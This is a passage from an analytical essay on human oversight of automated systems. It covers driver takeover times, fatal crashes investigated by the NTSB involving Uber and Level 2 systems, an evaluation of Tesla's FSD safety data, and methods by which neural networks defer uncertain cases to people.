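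Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for software agents. An organisation would plant known errors in an agent's output, and a user who missed them would take a break or receive more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An organisation can partly avoid this loss of trust by revealing each planted error after the test, so that people do not mistake it for a real one. It also has to remove any missed error before it can do harm, which is easy with an archived scan and much harder in a moving car.

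Training works better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey taught 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw the computer make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each output is, explaining how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. These measures need testing, because the explanations and confidence figures in earlier experiments did little to help people reject wrong answers. Cognitive forcing helped more in the meal experiment, but only partly solved the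 problem.

To preserve skill, Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most expensive training, since their operators learn least from ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI. But the Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. If AI was the cause, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human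 factors'* that training, procedures and better design can worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

An organisation can also monitor the supervisor's attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording how long people take over each review, since a falling review time with an unchanged approval rate may mean that they have stopped checking. They warn that employers could misuse these records to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking more carefully. Cameras that check where a supervisor is looking, such as those in some Level 2 cars, can detect when the supervisor looks away, but they would probably not have detected the drop in readers' performance in the Nottingham experiment. When readers used the AI tool, their detection rate for cancers that it had missed fell from 71% to 39%, but eye-tracking showed little change in how they looked at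 the images. Their eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each look lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

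## Supervising a car and the time a driver needs to take over

Even a skilled driver who is awake and looking ahead can react too late. Condition 4 of the argument for human backup requires that the person have time to act before the harm occurs. That time depends on the car's speed and how far away the driver can see the obstacle, so we can estimate roughly how much time a driver needs.

### From noticing a hazard to stopping the car

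To take over from the car, a supervising driver has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Someone driving manually goes through the same stages, but usually has both hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake. The supervising driver may first have to put down a phone and move their hands and feet back to the controls, and also has to realise that the car will not deal with the hazard by itself.

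Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) towards a broken-down lorry, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to brake after first seeing it. The car covers 30 × 2.5 = 75 metres before it starts to slow. Firm braking on a dry road reduces the speed by about 6 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. The car therefore needs 150 metres to stop, and it covers half of that before the driver brakes.

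The next table shows what happens if the lorry comes into view exactly 150 metres ahead.

| Time until the driver brakes | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 45 m | The car stops 30 m short of the lorry |
| 2.5 seconds | 75 m | The car just stops in time |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | It hits the lorry at about 48 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | It hits the lorry at about 84 km/h |
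| 5 seconds | 150 m | It hits the lorry at 108 km/h |

At city speed, braking half a second later can turn a stop into a collision. Steering around the lorry can take less distance than stopping, but the next lane must be free, and the driver needs time to check it.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of takeover times, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It collected 520 average times, each measured from an alarm or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, slightly longer than in the example, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

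Much of this range has little to do with how fast people can react. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown to the takeover, so they had no reason to hurry. In studies that compared a short warning with a longer one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time. Some other differences are more worrying. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers responded about 1.4 seconds more slowly to a purely visual request than to a sound or a vibration. They were also one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, but a driver on the road may have gone months without a takeover.

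An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most. If the average is 2.5 seconds, many drivers will take 3 or 4, with the consequences shown in the table above. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. They point out that the averages leave out people who did not react at all, and that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, so they decline to derive a safe warning time from their data. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. Fast takeovers can also be unsafe, since some drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

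The review's average takeover time was 2.14 seconds for Level 2 systems and 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above. Drivers who are supposed to be watching ought to respond faster than drivers who are allowed to read, and studies of higher levels tended to give people more time, so the shorter average does not mean Level 2 is safer. A short takeover time also helps little if the driver does not see a need to take over.

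*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested this last possibility with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The participants supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Some drivers had received reminders that succeeded in keeping their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some had also been told explicitly what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. They saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so the takeover failed at the second stage, understanding that they had to act.

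In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when supervising than when driving manually, and with less time left before a collision. Most of those driving manually acted before the hazard became urgent. A supervisor has a reason to wait, because the car usually brakes by itself and braking early interrupts it.

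### When the car has to ask

A Level 3 car removes the first stage of this problem by telling the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which the European Union, Britain and Japan apply, sets out how a Level 3 lane-keeping car must do this. The car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin to stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, and it must brake gently. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

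Ten seconds is long compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs about 160 more to stop at the gentle braking rate. The system has to drive that whole distance without the driver's help. A Level 3 car also monitors its driver, but mainly to check that the person is in the seat and awake.

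The regulation thus gives the driver time to take over only if the car detects that it needs help, so it does not cover errors the network misses. American regulators have questioned whether even Tesla's widely used Level 2 system can detect when camera visibility is poor.

Manufacturers have struggled to turn the Level 3 requirements into a product. From 2021, Honda leased about 100 cars in Japan with a system for traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic below 60 kilometres an hour, later raised the limit to 95, and also offered the system in parts of the United States. BMW followed with a system limited to 60. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz launched its revised S-Class without Drive Pilot and concentrated on Level 2 instead. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only on certain roads, with one limited to 50 kilometres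 an hour and the other to 80. By contrast, ordinary buyers can use Level 2 systems at full motorway speed, although these systems give the driver no guaranteed warning to take over.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

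The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. At about 70 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond can stop within about 80 metres. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

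The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point, because false alarms had made test cars brake violently. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. The design therefore relied on the employee to see the hazard without any prompt.

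Uber's test driver had been watching a video on her phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also held Uber's safety management partly responsible. Uber filmed its test drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber assumed that its drivers would stay alert, although Koopman and Osyk say a company has to demonstrate this.

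### Two cars that did not stop

Companies can train and supervise the test drivers they employ. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two accidents involving ordinary owners of the Ford Mustang Mach-E. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways as long as they watch the road.

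On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, one of these Fords was travelling at 120 kilometres an hour at night when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. A week later in Philadelphia, at about 3:15 a.m., another was travelling at about 115 kilometres an hour through roadworks with a limit of 72 kilometres an hour. It hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact in either crash.

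The stopping calculation gives different results for the two cases. The table uses the speeds and sight distances reported by the NTSB, and again assumes a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| | Distance at which the obstacle was visible | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, actual speed | 396 m | 176 m |
| Philadelphia, actual speed | 160 m | 163 m |
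| Philadelphia, at the speed limit | 160 m | 84 m |

In San Antonio the driver had more than twice the distance he needed, on a straight, lit road. In Philadelphia even an attentive driver might not have stopped in time at that speed, although braking would have made the collision much less severe. Another car may also have blocked the driver's view of the stationary cars for part of the approach. That other car's driver swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers.

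Neither car was likely to stop by itself. Above 105 kilometres an hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because at long range they could mistake a bridge or a sign for one. Emergency braking, a separate function, can respond to stationary vehicles, but only when the system is highly confident that it has found one. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to manage that at night and at motorway speed. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before the impact. The driver in San Antonio knew BlueCruise well in general, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention the cruise control's limitation, which was the weakness that mattered most in that crash.

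### What the driver monitoring missed

BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column and warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. A 0.2-second look at the road restarts the count.

The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning during that time. It had warned him twice earlier in the last half-minute, in which he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to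 respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

In Philadelphia the system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person take the same position in an identical car and look at a phone there, the system consistently classified him as watching the road. The NTSB also estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit, and BlueCruise does not check for impairment.

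A better monitoring system could have detected some of the driver's inattention. The European safety rating programme Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that warn a driver who has looked away for ten of the last thirty seconds, and it requires a two-second look at the road to restart the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have received another warning under that rule. Euro NCAP also requires the system to detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB recommended similar requirements for new American cars and asked Ford to improve its system.

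Monitoring of this kind still only measures where the driver is looking, so the drivers on the test track who watched the obstacle until they hit it would have passed any such check. The NTSB notes that systems that let the driver share the steering, and so keep the car less perfectly centred, seem to hold people's attention better. The improvement comes from giving the driver something to do, and it disappears once the manufacturer allows hands-free driving. Drivers' expectations of the system also matter, and these vary by make. In a survey of owners of three makes of car with Level 2 systems, the share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%.

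### An override in Katy

A driver can also crash after intervening. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove at high speed across a front lawn in Katy, near Houston, and into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76, who was inside. According to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), the driver told the sheriff's office he had been using Tesla's automated driving technology. Police reported that he was not drunk. NHTSA opened a special investigation three days after the crash.

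In July, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in this crash had overridden the system, as Campbell reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The crash had at first looked like another case of a supervisor failing to correct a network's error.

An override rules out the simplest explanation, that the driver let the car drive itself into a house, but it leaves at least two others. The system may have been driving correctly until the driver replaced its output with a wrong one, which would be a false override of the most serious kind. Or the system may have done something alarming, and the driver may have made matters worse by trying to correct it. The difference matters a lot to the manufacturer, because only the second would involve a fault in the network. In the argument for human backup, both would be failures of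 condition 5, that the person's interventions prevent more harm than they cause.

### Evidence that supervised driving is safer

Investigators study crashes because people died in them. Their reports leave out drivers who braked in time for a stationary car, so they cannot show how often supervision works. The best evidence for supervised driving comes from counting collisions over a very large number of miles.

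Tesla has published such a comparison for FSD (Supervised), its Level 2 system for motorways and city streets, to support an application for exemptions from European rules. Tesla's *Article 39* compares collisions per mile with the system on to collisions per mile when people drive Teslas themselves, separately for each type of road in North America. With the system on, major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent and minor collisions 48 to 59% less frequent than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The data for 2025 cover about 1.9 billion miles with the system and 25 billion miles of manual driving with those features.

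Tesla also compares FSD with a second baseline, its early cars without active safety features, and finds 71 to 90% fewer major collisions with FSD. The company considers these cars more representative of the average vehicle on the road. But the difference also includes the benefit of emergency braking and other improvements that do not depend on FSD, so the first baseline is more informative.

Separating the rates by type of road is important because motorways have fewer collisions per mile than city streets, and they accounted for 63% of the miles with FSD but only 46% of the manual miles in cars with active safety features. Comparing the overall rates would have made FSD look safer than it was. When the road safety researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier figures for Autopilot, Tesla's older system, to account for road type and driver age, most of its apparent advantage disappeared.

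Tesla states that it could not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations and do not prove that the system caused the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has one collision per million miles in good weather and three in bad weather, whether the system or a person is driving. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are in good weather, its rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 collisions per million miles. If 60% of manual miles are in good weather, the manual rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The system would appear to prevent a third of collisions even though it had no effect. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the description of the manual group mentions no such limit, so that group may include older cars and different kinds of owner.

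These objections do not refute the result, because only a strong bias could account for a 69% difference on main roads. The comparison also measures what matters for condition 5, the record of person and system together against that of the person alone. But it does not show how much the person contributes, since a low collision rate could mean either that drivers catch most of the system's errors or that the system makes few. Tesla reports that drivers received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, and takes this as a sign that they were highly attentive. The same inference would have been wrong for the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, where Ford's monitoring gave no warning in the last five seconds.

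The company's European tests are weaker evidence. Engineering drivers covered about 793,000 miles without a collision due to the system's performance. By a standard statistical rule, that result is consistent with a true rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. The distance is also far too short to assess the risk of death, since deaths on American roads occur roughly once in 80 million miles. The drivers worked for the programme, so they may have supervised more carefully than customers would.

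The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warnings. According to the NTSB's account, the Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates after adjustment for other factors, and the IIHS concluded that they were mainly a convenience. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, by contrast, have a well-established benefit.

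The IIHS counted all crashes of the equipped cars, whether or not the system was on. Its results are therefore not skewed by drivers choosing easy conditions for automation, but any benefit is diluted because people drive many of their miles manually. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and their systems did far less than Tesla's does now. The two findings are therefore compatible. Older partial automation seems to have added little safety beyond emergency braking, while a much more capable system might add some. An insurer's comparison of recent Teslas with and without FSD, driven by similar people, would help show whether it does.

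### Why crash reports cannot give a rate

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before impact. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. This difference in counts does not mean that Tesla's system is 70 times as dangerous as Ford's.

The database records crashes but not miles driven, so it can't show crash rates on its own. A system with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has ten times the crash rate of one with 50 in a billion, but both appear in the database as 50 crashes. Counts of special investigations have the same limitation. ABC News reports that NHTSA has opened 46 over the past decade into crashes of Teslas using driver assistance or self-driving technology, but it doesn't give the number of miles those systems drove.

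The count of crashes is also more incomplete for some manufacturers than for others, so a manufacturer that looks harder for its crashes will appear to have more of them. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of its reported incidents. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had opened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. More than half of new cars from the other major manufacturers can steer and control their speed at the same time, so the NTSB thinks many of their crashes probably never reach the database.

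The 30-second rule is deliberately broad, because a system can create a dangerous situation and hand control to the driver just before the impact. It also counts crashes that drivers cause after taking over from a system that was working properly. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the system detected, what it did and when the driver intervened. American rules do not require cars to keep such a record for Level 2 systems. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored this data recorded nothing, and in the Philadelphia crash it kept only the last two seconds. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require both automatic crash notification and the recording of this data, which would give regulators a more reliable count of crashes. To calculate a crash rate, they would also need manufacturers to publish how far their systems drive, on which roads and in what conditions.

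## Letting the network decide when to ask a person

People are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right, partly because nothing alerts them when it goes wrong. Deferral is an attempt to make the system alert them. The system handles most cases alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person, who can do other work in between. For example, a network that reads chest scans might report on 9,500 of 10,000 by itself and send a doctor the 500 it is most likely to have misread.

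If the network could reliably decide when to ask a person, that would restore much of the argument for human backup. The doctor would need to be attentive only when the network referred a scan, and errors would be common among those scans instead of very rare. A car of this kind would fall in Koopman and Osyk's fourth region, where the automation fails very rarely and detects most of its failures.

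In return, deferral adds a new condition: the network's errors must fall mostly among the cases it passes on. Nobody looks at the others, so for them the miss rate is 100%. If a is the share of cases the network keeps, r is its error rate on those cases and q is the person's error rate on the rest, the combined error rate is

E = a·r + (1 − a)·q

Suppose the network keeps 95% of the scans and misreads 0.5% of those, while the doctor misreads 10% of the scans it passes on. The combined error rate is then 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or just under 1%. The doctor makes about half of the errors despite reading only one scan in twenty. A hospital also can't estimate the error rate on these scans from the doctor's record on ordinary ones, because scans that are hard for a network may be harder than average for people too.

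### Weighing an error against a question

The oldest deferral rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A system should defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of asking. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a question cost c, and let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should defer whenever

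1 − p > c

If a misread scan does 10,000 euros of harm and a doctor's review costs 100 euros, c is 0.01. The network should then keep only the scans it has at least a 99% chance of reading correctly.

The rule requires p, but a network supplies only an estimate of it. A classifier computes a score for every possible answer and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence. If a network is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

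In selective prediction, the developer decides what share of cases the network may pass to a person, and the network passes on those with the lowest confidence. The developer doesn't have to put a number on how bad an error is. The share of cases the network keeps is its coverage. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the cases it keeps, but more work for people. The next table uses invented numbers to show this trade-off for a network that misreads 200 of 10,000 scans.

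| Coverage | Scans sent to a doctor | Network errors among them | Errors nobody checks | Error rate on the scans the network keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 500 | 80 | 120 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 150 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 190 | 10 | 0.2% |

The first 500 scans contain 80 errors, or about one in six. When coverage falls from 80% to 50%, the doctor reads another 3,000 scans to find 40 more errors. A hospital that wants to catch the last ten errors may have to give up most of the time it hoped to save. Breast screening programmes that let a network clear some images face the same problem.

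### Taking the person's errors into account

Chow's rule applies the same penalty each time the network asks a person, as if the person were equally reliable on all cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced learning to defer. Their method penalizes the system for the person's mistakes as well as the network's. Mozannar and Sontag prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the network to be right about the case.

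Each rule can defer to a person in cases where the other lets the network decide. The following table uses invented probabilities. It sets the penalty for asking in Chow's rule at 10%, so the rule defers whenever the network has less than a 90% chance of being right.

| Scan | Network's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
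| Ordinary | 97% | 96% | Keep | Keep |
| Badly blurred | 70% | 60% | Send | Keep |
| Odd shadow that the patient's history explains | 92% | 99% | Keep | Send |

A network's low confidence is not by itself a good reason to ask a person. With the blurred scan, for example, a person may be even less able to read it than the network, and a hospital would do better to repeat the scan. In the last row, the doctor has information that the network lacks. Mozannar and Sontag consider such cases the hard part, because the network has to estimate when that information will help without having access to it.

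To train such a system, developers need examples that record both the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of answers the network can give. Training minimises

loss = −log p(right answer) − k · log p(defer)

where p stands for the network's confidence in each option, and k is 1 if the person was right about the example and 0 if not. Raising the confidence in "defer" therefore reduces the loss only on examples that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising this loss leads to the best rule.

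They also explain why it can be a mistake to train the network first and add deferral later. In their example, a simple classifier has to sort cases from two groups, and an expert is always right about the larger one. A classifier trained on both groups fits neither well, because no single straight line separates the answers in both. Training the classifier together with the deferral rule lets it send the larger group to the expert and learn to classify the smaller group correctly.

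Such training improves the pair's combined performance but makes the network worse by itself. If the expert is on holiday or exhausted, the network will be least competent on the cases it used to send to the expert. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work on learning to defer assumes that the expert's reliability never changes. Their system uses the expert's recent right and wrong answers to adjust which cases it sends. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods.

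This is an improvement, but it requires quickly checking whether the expert's recent answers were right. In radiology, that usually takes far longer than a night shift, so most systems would have to rely on indirect signs of fatigue, such as the time of day or the number of cases already read.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers. A hospital can choose how often this set should contain the right one. The network handles cases where the set has only one answer, and a doctor handles those where it has several.

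Suppose the hospital wants the set to contain the right diagnosis at least 95% of the time. It collects 999 scans that have known diagnoses and were not used in training, and gives each an error score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the right diagnosis. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its limit. If the limit is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis in which the network has at least 15% confidence. A scan rated 90% healthy and 10% diseased gets the set {healthy}, so the network reports that diagnosis without asking a doctor. If the ratings are 60% and 40%, the set contains both diagnoses and the scan goes to a doctor.

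If the new scan comes from the same source as the 999 others, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being within the limit, and when it is, the set contains the right diagnosis. This proof assumes nothing about how the network works or whether its confidence is well calibrated, which makes the method attractive for an opaque network.

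Even with this guarantee, the network could be wrong on more than 5% of the scans it reports alone. The guarantee allows up to 500 failures in 10,000 scans, and a set that contains both diagnoses cannot be wrong, so all the failures are among the scans that the network reports alone. If it reports 8,000 alone, its error rate on them could be as high as 500 / 8,000, or about 6%. The 95% is also an average over all patients, so the network could fail on a much larger share of patients with small tumours.

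Most importantly, future cases have to resemble past ones. After the hospital buys a new scanner, a new scan's error score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the proof doesn't apply. The hospital can collect another 999 scans from the new machine, but a car that drives into fog has no time to collect new data.

### Two networks that disagree

All of these methods need some access to the network's confidence, which a manufacturer may not provide. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that needs only the network's final output. A second network performs the same task independently, and a person decides whenever the two disagree.

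Fridman and colleagues tested this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The main network, ResNet-50, mislabeled 25.2% of the photographs, and the second, VGG-16, mislabeled 29.0%. The two networks disagreed on 11,645 photographs, or 23.3%. They assumed that a person would label all of these correctly, which would reduce the error rate to 10.7%.

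Part of this improvement comes from having a person who makes no mistakes check nearly a quarter of the photographs. Sending that person the same number of photographs chosen at random would have reduced the error rate to 19.3%. Choosing photographs by disagreement is still far better than choosing them at random, since ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of the photographs on which the two networks differed. Averaging the two networks' answers without human help made little difference, giving an error rate of 24.4%.

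If the person instead mislabels a share q of the photographs they receive, the final error rate is 10.7% + 23.3% × q.

| Person's error rate on the photographs sent | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 15.4% |
| 40% | 20.0% |
| 62% | about 25%, the same as ResNet-50 alone |

The person doesn't have to be very good at labelling, because the network does so badly on these photographs. Even someone who mislabels two in five would improve the result.

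The errors that never reach a person are more worrying. A person checks a photograph only when the networks disagree, so no one catches the error when both give the same wrong label. This happened with 10.7% of all photographs and accounts for more than two-fifths of ResNet-50's errors. A more accurate person would not reduce this number. When the networks agreed, they were wrong about one time in seven.

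The two networks shared many errors, although Fridman and colleagues were surprised by how differently they failed. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 0.252 × 0.290 = 7.3% of the photographs, usually with different wrong labels. Instead, they gave the same wrong label to 10.7%. Geirhos and colleagues later found that other pairs of networks also shared many errors. Fridman's two networks had learned from the same photographs, so a second network trained on different data, or a different kind of sensor, might reveal more of the first network's errors.

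In *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2025) inspect steel surfaces using disagreement between several different models, along with heatmaps and an uncertainty estimate. To get the estimate, they run a network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. They report that these checks identified every wrong prediction in their demonstration. The result is encouraging for factories, where the camera, lighting and material can stay the same for years, but it doesn't show how well the checks would work if those conditions changed.

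Fridman and colleagues also tested their idea on the road. The main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the second was a neural network that had learned to steer from 420 hours of Autopilot driving. A program added up the difference between their steering angles over one second and gave a warning if the total exceeded a limit. The researchers checked whether the warnings coincided with 6,500 occasions when the driver or the car had ended automated steering.

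The program classified 90.4% of the one-second periods correctly. The paper's summary describes this figure as the share of difficult handovers that the method predicted, but it is the accuracy on an even mixture of periods near a handover and periods of uneventful driving. Periods near a handover are much rarer in real driving. The researchers counted the five seconds before each handover and one second after it, so the 6,500 handovers make up about 11 of the 420 hours. If the program erred in 9.6% of both kinds of period, it would warn correctly for about 10 hours and needlessly for about 39. About four in five warnings would be false alarms, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

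A handover is also an imperfect sign that Autopilot made an error, because a driver may take over just to leave the motorway. Fridman and colleagues installed the system in a Tesla, where it displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds of receiving a picture, which is fast enough, and seemed to help during a drive in evening traffic. But one demonstration can't establish how often the system would miss a danger.

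### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is also when asking a person matters most. For example, suppose we turn the score of the stop-sign classifier described earlier, the weighted sum s, into a confidence with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. If every pixel becomes five times as bright, the score rises to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although the brighter picture contains no new evidence of a stop sign.

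Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Their theorem covers the common type of network that turns negative values into zero between layers. As inputs move further from the training data in almost any direction, such a network eventually behaves like a single weighted sum, and its confidence in some answer approaches 100%. The brightness of a real photograph has an upper limit, so the theorem does not prove that a car's network will be overconfident in fog. But it shows that confidence does not necessarily fall as inputs become less like the training data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on images of noise, which helped reduce overconfidence for realistic brightness values.

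*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested less extreme conditions by applying increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortions to test images and comparing several ways of estimating confidence. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method was used. Correcting a network's confidence using ordinary images worked well for other ordinary images but not for distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best on distorted images.

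Suppose a developer lets a car act alone whenever its network is at least 99% confident, because such outputs are wrong only 1% of the time in clear weather. In fog, the network may reach 99% confidence less often and still be wrong in 10% of the cases where it does. The error rate among the outputs the car acts on alone would then be ten times higher, even though the car would seem more cautious because it asks for help more often.

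Developers can instead train a separate detector that ignores the network's confidence and looks for unfamiliar inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no training procedure can guarantee that such a detector works if the unfamiliar inputs may come from anywhere. The training data contain only familiar inputs, and many different boundaries around them fit equally well. One boundary might exclude fog but include smoke, and the data don't show which boundary the developer will need. A guarantee is also impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as a clear but overcast morning and a light mist may do. The paper also identifies conditions under which detection can be learned, so its result doesn't rule out detectors for specific, known hazards such as fog.

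Recent experiments on learning to defer are consistent with these limits. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested deferral methods on images with moderate blur or noise that had been absent from training, and found that methods which learn when to defer struggled. Lowering the penalty for deferring should send more cases to a person, but with one method it sometimes sent fewer. Another method did particularly badly on noisy images. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical study of systems that can choose among several experts, still assumes that conditions stay fixed during use, and acknowledges that changes in the experts' behaviour or availability would require a different model.

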